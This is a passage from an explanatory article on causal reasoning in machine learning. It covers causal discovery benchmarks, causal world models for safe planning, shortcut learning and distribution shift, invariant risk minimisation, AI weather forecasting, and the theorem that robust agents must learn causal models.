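where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The diagonal of the k-th power of B ⊙ B is nonzero only if some variable leads back to itself in k arrows. The exponential adds up the powers for every k, so the left-hand side is zero only if there are no loops at all.

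With stronger assumptions about the mechanisms, a system can infer the causal direction even between two variables. LiNGAM assumes that effects are linear and that the noise is independent of the causes and not normally distributed. Let X be a fair coin toss worth 0 or 1, and let Y be X plus a second fair coin toss. The noise in Y is the second toss, which is independent of X. In the reverse direction, the uncertainty about X depends on Y, because X is known when Y is 0 or 2 but is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when Y is 1. Only the direction from X to Y therefore fits the assumption of independent noise. If X and the noise were both normally distributed, both directions would fit it, and the data would not reveal which variable was the cause.

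Experiments require fewer assumptions. If the hospital assigns the drug by coin toss, hidden common causes no longer matter, so when half of the patients in each group are severely ill, the drug does not cause severe illness. But the experiment must change only the drug, and it shows that the drug affects recovery without showing whether it does so directly or through another variable. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, point out that much research on causal learning asks how to infer causes from passive observation, while people simplify the problem by acting and watching what happens.

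Discovery methods remain unreliable in broad tests. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 1,200 structural causal models whose graphs are known. Each method received an F1 score, which is 1 if it finds every arrow and adds no false ones. On 1,000 observational cases from randomly generated models, PC scored 0.31 and NOTEARS 0.28, while a control that puts the variables in random order and fits regressions also scored 0.28. GIES, which searches over graph scores, reached 0.48. FoundCause, a neural network pretrained on many causal systems, scored highest, at 0.62. Li and colleagues warn that such pretrained systems may do well partly because the test resembles their training data. Replacing 200 of the 1,000 cases with experimental ones helped only some methods. On models built around scientific formulas, it raised the score of the pretrained system AVICI from 0.33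 to 0.41 but lowered that of IGSP from 0.21 to 0.16.

### A learner with one mechanism per variable

The direction of arrows is easier to find when the data show how a system changes over time, because causes come before their effects. The learner then only has to find which variables at one moment influence which at the next. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) built such a learner for programs that should foresee the consequences of an action before taking it. For example, a coding agent's change to a database might run without errors but silently remove a rule that other services depend on.

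The learner is a world model, a learned representation of how an environment's state changes, including in response to actions. Its name is the action-conditioned latent structural causal model, or AC-LSCM. Each variable zᵢ has its own mechanism, a small neural network fᵢ:

zᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(Aᵢ ⊙ z(t)) + noise

Aᵢ is a row of ones and zeros that removes every variable except the causes of zᵢ from the input to fᵢ. Together, these rows make up the causal graph. Training starts with all arrows present and adds a small penalty for each, so an arrow tends to remain only if it improves the predictions by more than its penalty.

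An action is an intervention in the sense of a structural causal model. It sets one variable to a chosen value, replacing the mechanism that would otherwise determine that variable. It affects other variables only through the arrows in the causal graph, starting one step later.

With enough data, an ordinary network that takes the state and the action as inputs could learn the same predictions, because nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome here. Madapathi expected the causal structure to help mainly when data are scarce or actions are unfamiliar. If the model has learned each mechanism separately, it can predict the effect of setting two variables at once, even if only one was set at a time in its training data.

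A planner uses the model to choose between six actions. It simulates each for three steps and rejects any whose predicted outcome crosses a safety limit at any point. From the rest, it picks the one expected to do best on a separate goal. If none remain, it takes no action. Actions affect the variable with the safety limit through other variables, so the model has to predict indirect effects.

### What the experiment found

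Madapathi generated five random graphs with 10 variables and two with 20. To produce the training data, Madapathi set a randomly chosen variable to a random value about half the time. The main comparison used 10,000 steps of this data. The three baselines had no causal structure: a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses the state and predicts the next one with a single network; a recurrent network in the style of the Dreamer system; and a small transformer. The study included 408 training runs in total.

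The measure of safety is excess violations. It is 0 for a planner that knows the true mechanisms and 1 for a planner that assumes actions change nothing. On one graph, these two planners chose unsafe actions in 3.7% and 37.7% of episodes. AC-LSCM did so in 7.6%, which gives (7.6 − 3.7)/(37.7 − 3.7), or about 0.11. The averages were as follows:

| Model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
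|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-LSCM | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| AC-LSCM without the arrow penalty | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| VAE | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| VAE, corrected actions | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Recurrent network, corrected actions | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Transformer, corrected actions | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| AC-LSCM with learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

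AC-LSCM found the exact graph in all 15 main runs with 10 variables, but missed two to four arrows per run with 20 variables. When actions set two variables, which never happened in training, its excess violations were 0.18, compared with 0.28 for the best baseline. When actions set one variable, the difference from the best baseline was within the noise, and AC-LSCM was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs.

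Its three-step predictions were more accurate in all 396 paired comparisons. These comparisons cover only 33 combinations of graph, random seed and amount of data, with six versions of the baselines and two kinds of action for each, so the evidence is less broad than the total makes it look.

"Corrected actions" in the table means that Madapathi programmed a baseline's planner to handle actions correctly, so the baseline did not have to learn this. The planner predicts the next state as if nobody had acted, overwrites the variables that the action sets, and continues from there. On two-variable actions in the smaller graphs, this cut the VAE's excess violations from 0.40 to 0.28, closing about half of the gap to AC-LSCM. Without the arrow penalty, AC-LSCM keeps nearly every arrow and has 0.27 excess violations, so most of its remaining advantage in this test seems to come from the sparse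 graph.

All of this depends on AC-LSCM receiving the right variables. In another version, the model had to compress its observations into latent variables, which are internal quantities that it learns, and it did worse than every baseline. An action on the third observed variable changed the third latent variable, but nothing in training ensured that the two represented the same thing. The model could still predict the next step fairly well on familiar data, but its simulations of new actions were wrong.

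Madapathi has withdrawn an earlier version's claim of a 36-fold reduction in safety violations compared with a transformer. The earlier model had learned a graph with no arrows in every run. Madapathi had taken the graph's 8 errors as a sign of accuracy, but they were the 8 arrows in the true graph, all of which the model had missed. The task also tested only direct effects, with unsafe values outside the range seen in training. When the unsafe values were inside that range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

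The new version is much more careful, but it is still a preprint by a single author, and its results for larger systems rest on two graphs. The test systems closely match the model's assumptions: every variable is visible, each depends on a few others one step earlier, and the noise is additive. Madapathi acknowledges that this is the most favourable setting for AC-LSCM. The experiment shows that causal structure can help when the designer already knows the right variables, but it provides little evidence about robots or language models, which have to find them.

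### Learning the variables as well

Methods for causal representation learning are designed to recover the underlying variables, and often the causal graph connecting them, from raw data such as images. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three such methods on a real apparatus, a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and light sensors. Five settings control the apparatus: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The researchers chose these settings, so they knew the true values of the variables the methods were meant to recover.

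None of the methods consistently recovered the five settings. One that learns from experiments on each variable scored 0.89 out of 1 on simulated images but 0.29 on real ones, where it also produced a very different graph each time it ran. A second recovered the colours of the light but not the filter angles. A third, CITRIS, failed on both real and simulated images, even though it received information about which setting had changed at each step. The images contained enough information to recover the settings, since an ordinary network trained on the correct values could predict all five.

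This is stronger evidence than the failure of AC-LSCM's latent version, because the system is real and the methods are other researchers' published work. Gamella and colleagues note that failure on such a simple system is more informative than success would be. By contrast, *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results for a pretrained discovery model on data from a light tunnel of this kind, but the model receives named measurements instead of images. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) does use latent variables, and reports that a causal graph over them improves both generalisation and counterfactual predictions.

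Identifying the objects in a scene beforehand makes the problem easier. In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) trained a transformer to predict how objects move while using as few connections between them as possible. The connections can change from moment to moment, so two billiard balls are connected when they are about to collide but not when they are far apart. Training removes connections only while the prediction error is no higher than that of a fully connected model.

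In a version of the game Pong, this sparse model and an ordinary transformer predicted about equally well, with errors of 8.60 and 8.83. But the sparse model's graphs contained 1.5 mistakes on average, against 6.4 for graphs derived from the ordinary transformer's attention. On real traffic data the prediction errors were 0.52 and 0.51, and the sparse model's graph was again closer to the one people had drawn. Its predictions also changed less when the researchers removed irrelevant objects, and it adapted better to new physics after seeing five examples. So two systems can predict about equally well even if one represents causes more accurately. But in the two simulated environments, Lei and colleagues supplied the true outline of each object, so this model did not have to find its own variables either.

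Yang and colleagues propose a robot that would also work out how the same situation would have turned out under a different action. If a robot pushes a red block into a blue one, their model infers the blocks' mass and friction from the result and reruns the scene with, for example, a grasp in place of the push, which may remove the arrow from red to blue. They prove that recorded outcomes cannot determine these answers, for the same reason that the hospital's perfect trial could not. The model's built-in structure therefore has to supply them. They describe experiments to test the design but report no results.

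Research on causal reinforcement learning focuses more on using causal structure than on discovering it. In the framework of Bareinboim and colleagues, the environment is a full structural causal model, while the agent has a simpler one, such as a causal graph without the mechanisms. The agent can use this simpler model to decide which variables are worth changing, or to combine other people's records with its own trials. For example, the hospital's records imply that the drug would cure at most 79% of patients if everyone took it. If the agent's trials show that another treatment cures 85%, it could rule out the drug without testing it.

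### Built-in structure or learning at scale

Researchers disagree about how much of this structure designers should provide. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argues in his "Bitter Lesson" that general methods with a lot of computation usually beat attempts to recreate human thinking by hand. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, researchers in the 1970s asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out any expertise the doctors could not put into words. Large language models owe much of their success to general methods and large amounts of computation instead.

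Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". He wants systems to have an explicit world model so that they can simulate the results of an action before taking it. His proposed architecture, JEPA, predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of every pixel or word. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which follows this design, enabled a robot to move objects it had not seen before. LeCun would build in the separation between a world model and a system that acts, but leave the content to learning rather than write causal graphs by hand. Other designers build in less, such as a preference for predictors that work in several environments or for simple physical laws.

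Lange and Kording argue that scale alone is not enough for causal learning, because of confounding. They name two remedies, expert knowledge and a different kind of data, such as experiments. Sutton's position is compatible with experiments, since a general-purpose learner can run them. Lange and Kording also criticise structural causal models as too rigid, because people easily transfer what they know about cups to bowls, and this is awkward to express in a fixed graph. Lange and Kording recommend "good enough" models over mathematical guarantees.

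Madapathi's results partly support both sides. On three of the 10-variable graphs, the VAE's prediction error was 2.5 times that of AC-LSCM after 500 training steps but only 1.4 times after 10,000, as expected if data can replace built-in structure. On unfamiliar two-variable actions, however, the VAE's excess violations were 0.19 higher than AC-LSCM's after 500 steps and still 0.17 higher after 10,000. In CausalArena, the pretrained FoundCause beat every hand-designed discovery method on observational data, which supports Sutton's view, although such systems learn from simulations in which people have specified the causes. These experiments all used far smaller systems than the ones LeCun and Sutton are arguing about.

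## Which predictors hold up when conditions change

In the hospital example, as long as doctors keep giving the drug mostly to severe cases, the best forecasts a program can make from the prescription alone are 58% recovery for treated patients and 72% for untreated ones. The causal recovery rates, 70% with the drug and 60% without it, would be less accurate forecasts.

Now suppose the doctors reverse their habits and give the drug to 20% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in:

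| Patients | Recovery rate before | Recovery rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 58% | 82% |
| Untreated | 72% | 48% |
| Severe, treated | 50% | 50% |
| Severe, untreated | 40% | 40% |
| Mild, treated | 90% | 90% |
| Mild, untreated | 80% | 80% |

The old forecasts are now wrong by 24 percentage points for both treated and untreated patients. A program that also uses severity is still accurate, because severity and the drug are the only direct causes of recovery in this example, and the mechanism linking them to recovery does not depend on how doctors prescribe. Ordinary supervised training on both columns is enough to learn the four stable rates, without a causal graph. Those rates would change only if the mechanism changed, for example if the disease became resistant to the drug.

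### Shortcuts in medicine, driving and games

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large health care project in the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a program assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.) But a less accurate system, which produced rules that people could read, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

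In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. A program that sent them home as low-risk would have removed the treatment that lowered their risk.

In a sense, asthma did cause the lower death rate, because it led doctors to give more intensive care. So even a feature that affects the outcome can mislead if its effect depends on something that is about to change. The relationship between survival and its direct causes, such as the state of the lungs and the care received, is the most likely to last.

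The researchers knew how to correct the neural networks for asthma, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression instead. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the patients with a model that adds up a separate, readable risk curve for each feature and for some pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than that of random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). It had also learned the asthma pattern, and it rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more intensive care too. A doctor can delete or redraw such a curve, but recognizing the mistake takes medical knowledge, because it wouldn't show up in tests on patients treated under the same policy. Caruana (2022) pointed out that the unedited model works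 well for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

Imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions, has a similar problem. In an earlier example, the program's input did not include the tail light that a human driver was reacting to. De Haan and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied programs that receive all the information the expert uses but are not told which of their inputs the expert uses. Giving such a program extra information can make it perform worse.

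The expert's previous action is a common example of a predictor that fails when conditions change. Suppose a recording of a human driver samples ten moments per second, and the driver presses or releases the brake twice a minute. A program that always repeats the previous action is right at 598 of the 600 moments in each minute. But if it drives a car and starts with the brake released, it never brakes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues write in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) that causally confused programs have a low error on recorded data but perform poorly once their own actions determine what happens next.

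De Haan and colleagues proposed training policies for many possible causal graphs and finding the right graph by trying the policies out in the environment. They tested this only in simplified settings, and the number of graphs grows exponentially with the number of variables. More recent methods use other information about what matters to the expert. For example, *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human expert was looking.

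A program that learns from its own actions can also pick up a shortcut. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had always earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not train agents to pursue one rather than the other.

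The score alone may not show whether an agent has learned to seek the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of new levels, but a baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent collects the coin in passing, did so in 55.50%. The small difference might only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Moving the coin during training solves much of the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin placed at random within the last fifth of the level learned to collect it anywhere. Random placement breaks the link between the coin and the end of the level, just as assigning a drug at random breaks the link between how sick patients are and whether they receive it.

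### Training for relationships that stay the same

Designers cannot always randomise the shortcut, but they may have data from several environments, such as hospitals with different prescribing habits. The usual method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data and minimises the average loss. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares the environments and searches for features whose relationship to the outcome is the same in all of them.

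The program has two parts. Φ turns the input into a set of features, and w turns these features into a prediction. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, IRM solves

minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises R_e(w ∘ Φ) in every training environment e

Suppose the hospital's records from before and after the doctors changed their habits are two environments. If Φ passes on only the prescription, the best forecast for treated patients is 58% in one environment and 82% in the other, so no single w is best in both. When Φ passes on severity as well, the same four recovery rates are the best forecasts in both environments, so the condition holds.

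This problem is hard to solve exactly. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty to the loss, as *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes:

minimise Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ × ‖∇_w R_e(w · Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

The penalty is zero if scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment. Some predictors that use shortcuts also meet this condition. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that IRM in this form can fail on very simple problems and even do worse than ERM.

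Their result builds on Colored MNIST, a common test in which a program classifies handwritten digits whose colour usually matches the label in training. Suppose the shape indicates the right label 90% of the time in every environment, while the colour does so 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in another. A program that uses only the shape is always 90% confident. A second program also follows the shape, but is 98% confident when the colour agrees and 65% when it disagrees. With squared loss, both programs have zero IRMv1 penalty in every possible environment. The second also has a lower training loss (0.27 against 0.36, with labels of +1 and −1), so IRMv1 selects it. If the colour is then right only 10% of the time, this program is still 98% confident whenever shape and colour agree, but it is right in only half of those cases. According to *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*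 (2022), with squared loss this failure can happen when the stable feature (here, the shape) is wrong less than 14.64% of the time, even with infinitely many training environments.

The exact version of IRM has problems too. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) gave precise conditions for its success in linear models and found that it often fails. The guarantee requires more training environments than shortcut features, which is hard to satisfy for photographs. For nonlinear models, they proved that a classifier can be almost optimal by IRM's standard and still rely on shortcuts for most test inputs, which makes it worse than chance in sufficiently unfamiliar environments.

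### Causal features on real data

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether such methods help in practice. Domain generalisation means predicting well in an environment that contributed no training data. Earlier studies were hard to compare because they used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. The way settings are chosen matters because a method can look robust if researchers tune it on the environment that is supposed to be new. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing settings. Carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art across all the datasets.

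Later results have been mostly similar. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) found that most methods did about as well as ERM on another benchmark, WILDS, although it reports gains for its own causal method. However, these benchmarks rarely reverse a shortcut. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that, apart from Colored MNIST, the DomainBed datasets do not focus on misleading correlations. Standard methods can fail badly when a test does reverse a shortcut. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), they did well in the Colored MNIST environments where the colour usually matched the label but poorly in the one where it usually didn't.

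A more direct test is to give a program only the causes of an outcome and see whether it generalises better. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, ran this test on 16 tasks, such as predicting income in a new region of the United States, or diabetes in people of a different race from those in the training data. They used medical and social research to sort the features of each dataset. For diabetes, they classed 4 of the 25 features as causal (education, former smoking, sex and marital status). A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features also included some, such as obesity and exercise, that may affect diabetes but may also result from it. They classed six features, including high blood pressure and heart disease, as anti-causal, meaning effects of diabetes.

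For each set of features, they trained many kinds of model and chose the best using only data from the original environments. The main results came from 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both the original and new environments, within the margin of error. The wider causal set also did at least as well as the narrower one in every task. Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In 7 of the 16 tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less in the new environment when models used all the features. Models with the narrower causal set lost less accuracy in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and only because they made the same prediction for nearly every patient.

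IRM and other causal training methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Causal discovery algorithms helped even less. The PC algorithm found causes in only 4 of 14 tasks, and some of the causes it named were clearly effects. For example, it named the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

Nastl and Hardt also trained about 460,000 more models to check their results. They removed causal features one at a time, added others to the wider set, and tried 500 random sets of features in each of 14 tasks. The only exceptions came from the task of predicting whether students at a new school would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill that the question tested improved accuracy. But that skill almost certainly affects whether students answer correctly, so this result doesn't favour causal features either.

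Nastl and Hardt do not claim to have refuted the theory. A model that uses all the direct causes of an outcome has the lowest possible worst-case error when environments differ only through interventions on variables other than the outcome. A separate theorem shows that robustness to every such shift requires a causal model. But the best model for the worst case need not be the best for the shifts that occur in practice. The datasets are also unlikely to record every cause. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with the narrow causal set did little more than predict the most common answer, so the comparison partly reflects the effect of having too little information.

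### Why leaving out non-causal features costs accuracy

An effect can be a very good predictor of its cause. Suppose the hospital adds a blood test on the third day that correctly shows whether a patient is recovering 95% of the time. The test does not influence recovery. A program that uses only severity and treatment predicts the outcome correctly for 67% of patients, while one that also uses the blood test is right for 95%. If another hospital's laboratory is less careful, the second program will lose accuracy, but it will still do better than the first until the test is wrong for about a third of patients. Only a severe change, such as a laboratory swapping its codes for normal and abnormal, would make it much worse than the first. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in simulations, where causal features did best only if the shift was strong and affected only the anti-causal features.

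Non-causal features can also stand in for causes that nobody recorded. Suppose the hospital doesn't record severity but does record who arrived by ambulance, and that 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones arrive that way. Arriving by ambulance does not itself affect recovery. But when the doctors reverse their prescribing habits, a program that uses both ambulance arrival and the prescription is wrong by about 11 percentage points for each group of patients, compared with 24 for a program that uses the prescription alone.

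In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains Nastl and Hardt's results. They think environments differ mainly in hidden confounders, such as state economic policies that affect both household income and who receives food stamps. They simulated data in which an outcome rises with an input within every environment, but the average level of a hidden confounder differs between environments. Both a model trained on the pooled data and one trained with IRM wrongly predicted that the outcome falls as the input rises. Adding a non-causal feature that carried information about the confounder improved the predictions.

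They also tested models on eight datasets that Nastl and Hardt had used. The table gives average accuracy in familiar environments and then in new ones:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 81.2% → 69.9% | 84.8% → 76.7% | 85.2% → 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 80.5% → 69.7% | 81.9% → 73.8% | 83.6% → 73.3% |
| IRM | 67.9% → 61.2% | 68.2% → 63.0% | 71.2% → 64.9% |

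Most of the improvement comes from adding the arguably causal features. The remaining features add little in new environments, and they slightly reduce the neural network's accuracy. These averages come from randomly chosen settings, so careful tuning might raise IRM's scores.

Reddy and colleagues' evidence for hidden confounding is weaker than their evidence on accuracy. They infer confounding from changes in the data between environments, but a change in the mechanism that produces the outcome could cause the same changes. They also estimate how much the relationship between inputs and outcome changes, and get values around 2 for most datasets, although this quantity cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome.

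Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. In three of the datasets where causal features had done worst, they found that many of these features had the least stable relationships with the outcome. Race and place of birth, for example, predicted income differently in different regions. They conclude that either Nastl and Hardt had misclassified the features or important confounders were missing. Another possibility is that these features are distant causes, like asthma in the pneumonia records. Place of birth affects income through schools, employers and local laws, all of which differ between regions.

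Machlanski and colleagues also simulated an outcome that depends on a causal feature x and some other features r, with the effect of r reversed in the new environment. A model that used only x then did better. However, r helps determine the outcome in their equation, so on a structural reading r is also a cause, though its effect is unstable. The simulation therefore shows the value of stable features more than that of causal ones.

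The case for causal features is stronger when someone plans to change the inputs. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) simulated the effects of smoking and diet on lung cancer and included lung volume as a non-causal feature. Models with all three features predicted cancer slightly better in another observational study, but models without lung volume did better in a simulated clinical trial. The same distinction applies to insurers and doctors using the pneumonia model. Nastl and Hardt's tasks all resemble the insurer's, because nobody assigned the features.

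### Weather models and record-breaking events

In weather forecasting, learned models can be compared with detailed physics-based models, which calculate how the atmosphere will change from equations for its motion and heat. Learned models such as Pangu-Weather and GraphCast instead train on decades of past weather to predict what comes next. If they had learned only the patterns of ordinary weather, they should do well on normal days and fail on events more extreme than any in their training data.

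Some evidence fits this expectation. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted tropical cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that physics-based models also forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models.

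Later studies dispute this as a general conclusion. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that physics-based and learned models contain similar amounts of information about extremes, and that their ranking depends strongly on the scoring method. Many learned models give a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose Friday's temperature is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42 degrees, and the record is 41. A forecast of 40 has the smallest expected squared error, but a model that always forecasts this way will never predict a record, even though one in three such Fridays sets one. Scoring only the days when a record occurred, as Zhang and colleagues did, makes this model look poor and leaves out the false alarms of a model that predicts records too often. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme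 Events* (2026), which measures how informative forecasts are in a way that allows for poor calibration, found that GraphCast and another learned model, FuXi, did best in most settings, including for thresholds at record levels.

Newer learned models avoid the averaging problem by forecasting probabilities for a range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that such models beat the leading physics-based ensemble on extreme heat over land and missed far fewer records. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 tropical cyclones and finds that the two learned models in operational use beat the physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than across the globe.

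Learned weather models can predict some events beyond anything in their training data. This shift is fairly mild, because a record heatwave follows the same physical laws as an ordinary one and often exceeds the old record only slightly. The models also rely on physics indirectly, since much of their training data comes from reanalyses, which combine past observations with a physics-based model to reconstruct the weather.

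## When success requires a causal model

A record heatwave is a mild distribution shift, as were most of the shifts in Nastl and Hardt's datasets. A system can handle many such shifts without knowing what causes what. It is harder to see how a system could handle every change that someone might make to its environment without that knowledge.

Pearl has argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. Conant and Ashby made a similar claim in the title of their 1970 paper on the good regulator theorem, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They proved something weaker. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that, under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows only that the best regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. The response may even be the same for every state. For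 example, the best controller for a building that is always too cold might leave the heating on all the time, and it would still count as a model of the building under the theorem.

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that keeps making good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, whatever its architecture or training.

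### What the theorem assumes

The agent makes a single decision, possibly after observing some variables, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy in the same conditions minus the expected utility of its own policy.

The task must be unmediated, meaning that the decision does not change anything in the environment that affects the utility. Classifying an X-ray is unmediated because the label does not alter the patient's lungs, while steering a robot is mediated because each movement changes the robot's position.

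The best decision must also depend on the environment. If a painkiller helped every patient, an agent that always prescribed it would do perfectly in every hospital without knowing anything about disease.

Finally, the agent's regret must stay below some limit δ under every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as setting it to a constant, shifting it by a fixed amount or swapping yes and no. "Give the drug to severe cases" is not a local intervention, because it makes treatment depend on severity, which assumes something about the direction of the arrows. In a mixture, each intervention happens with a certain probability. The interventions cover all the variables in the environment, including common causes and variables the agent cannot observe.

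The agent knows which intervention has taken place but cannot train in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt chose this version of the task because it is easier than adapting to unannounced changes, so any knowledge it requires is also necessary for the harder task.

Under these assumptions, an observer can work out a causal model from the agent's decisions. The observer must know the utility function, the list of variables and what the agent would decide under each mixture. The model is a causal Bayesian network, which consists of the causal graph and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. It covers every variable that influences the utility, directly or indirectly. If the agent's regret is zero, the network is exact.

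The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but never its average.

### Finding where the decision switches

Richens and Everitt illustrate the proof with an agent that chooses between two options, while two hidden yes-or-no variables determine which is better. One of their examples is a doctor who decides whether to give pain relief to patients with diseases that nobody can observe directly. Suppose the two variables are infection and inflammation, and that the benefit of the painkiller minus its cost is as follows:

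| | No inflammation | Inflammation |
|---|---|---|
| No infection | −2 | +3 |
| Infection | +1 | +6 |

Withholding the painkiller is worth 0. The doctor makes one choice for the whole ward, where 30% of patients have an infection. Infection causes inflammation, which affects 60% of infected patients and 20% of the others. The observer knows the table but not these percentages.

Suppose someone cures every infection. Now 20% of patients have inflammation, so the painkiller is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1 on average, and the doctor withholds it. From this choice alone, the observer can infer only that the painkiller's average value is negative.

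The observer therefore looks for a second intervention that would change the doctor's mind. If every patient had inflammation but no infection, the painkiller would be worth 3. When a share q of the ward receives the first intervention and the rest receive the second, its average value is

q × (−1) + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 4q

The doctor prescribes the painkiller when q is below 0.75 and withholds it when q is above 0.75. By trying different values of q, the observer finds this switching point, where both choices are equally good. If V is the unknown value of the painkiller after the first intervention, then

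0.75 × V + 0.25 × 3 = 0, so V = −1

If p is the share of patients with inflammation after the first intervention, then 3p − 2(1 − p) = −1, so p = 20%.

The observer then considers a ward where everyone has an infection, and mixes it with one where nobody has either condition. The doctor switches at q = 1/3, which gives V = 4 and p = 60%. Infection therefore raises the rate of inflammation from 20% to 60%. The same procedure in the other direction gives an infection rate of 30% whether everyone or nobody has inflammation, so inflammation does not cause infection. The observer has inferred the direction of causation and all three percentages from the doctor's prescriptions alone.

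In larger environments, the proof starts with the direct causes of the utility and works backwards along each chain of causes, one variable at a time. Variables that affect only what the agent observes need a similar procedure that starts from the agent's observations.

### Imperfect agents

Real agents have some regret, so the switching point is less precise. Suppose the doctor's choices can be up to 0.3 points worse than the best choice. The doctor may then switch anywhere between q = 0.675 and q = 0.825, and the observer's estimate of the 20% could be anywhere from 11% to 27%. If the doctor's regret is at most 0.15 points, the estimate will be between 16% and 24%. Richens and Everitt prove that the worst-case error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small.

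As regret increases, weak causal relationships are the first to become undetectable. If infection raised the rate of inflammation from only 20% to 22%, a doctor with a regret of 0.3 could act the same as one who thought infection had no effect. The method then omits the arrow from infection to inflammation, but it never adds an arrow that does not exist.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. They simulated agents that chose at random whenever both options were within the permitted regret. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the original difference in value between the two options, the method found the right causal structure about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing the direction of the arrow.

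They also prove the converse, so a good causal model is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of robustness. Someone with a causal model that includes all common causes can calculate the best decision after any intervention, for any utility that depends on the variables in the model. Small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret.

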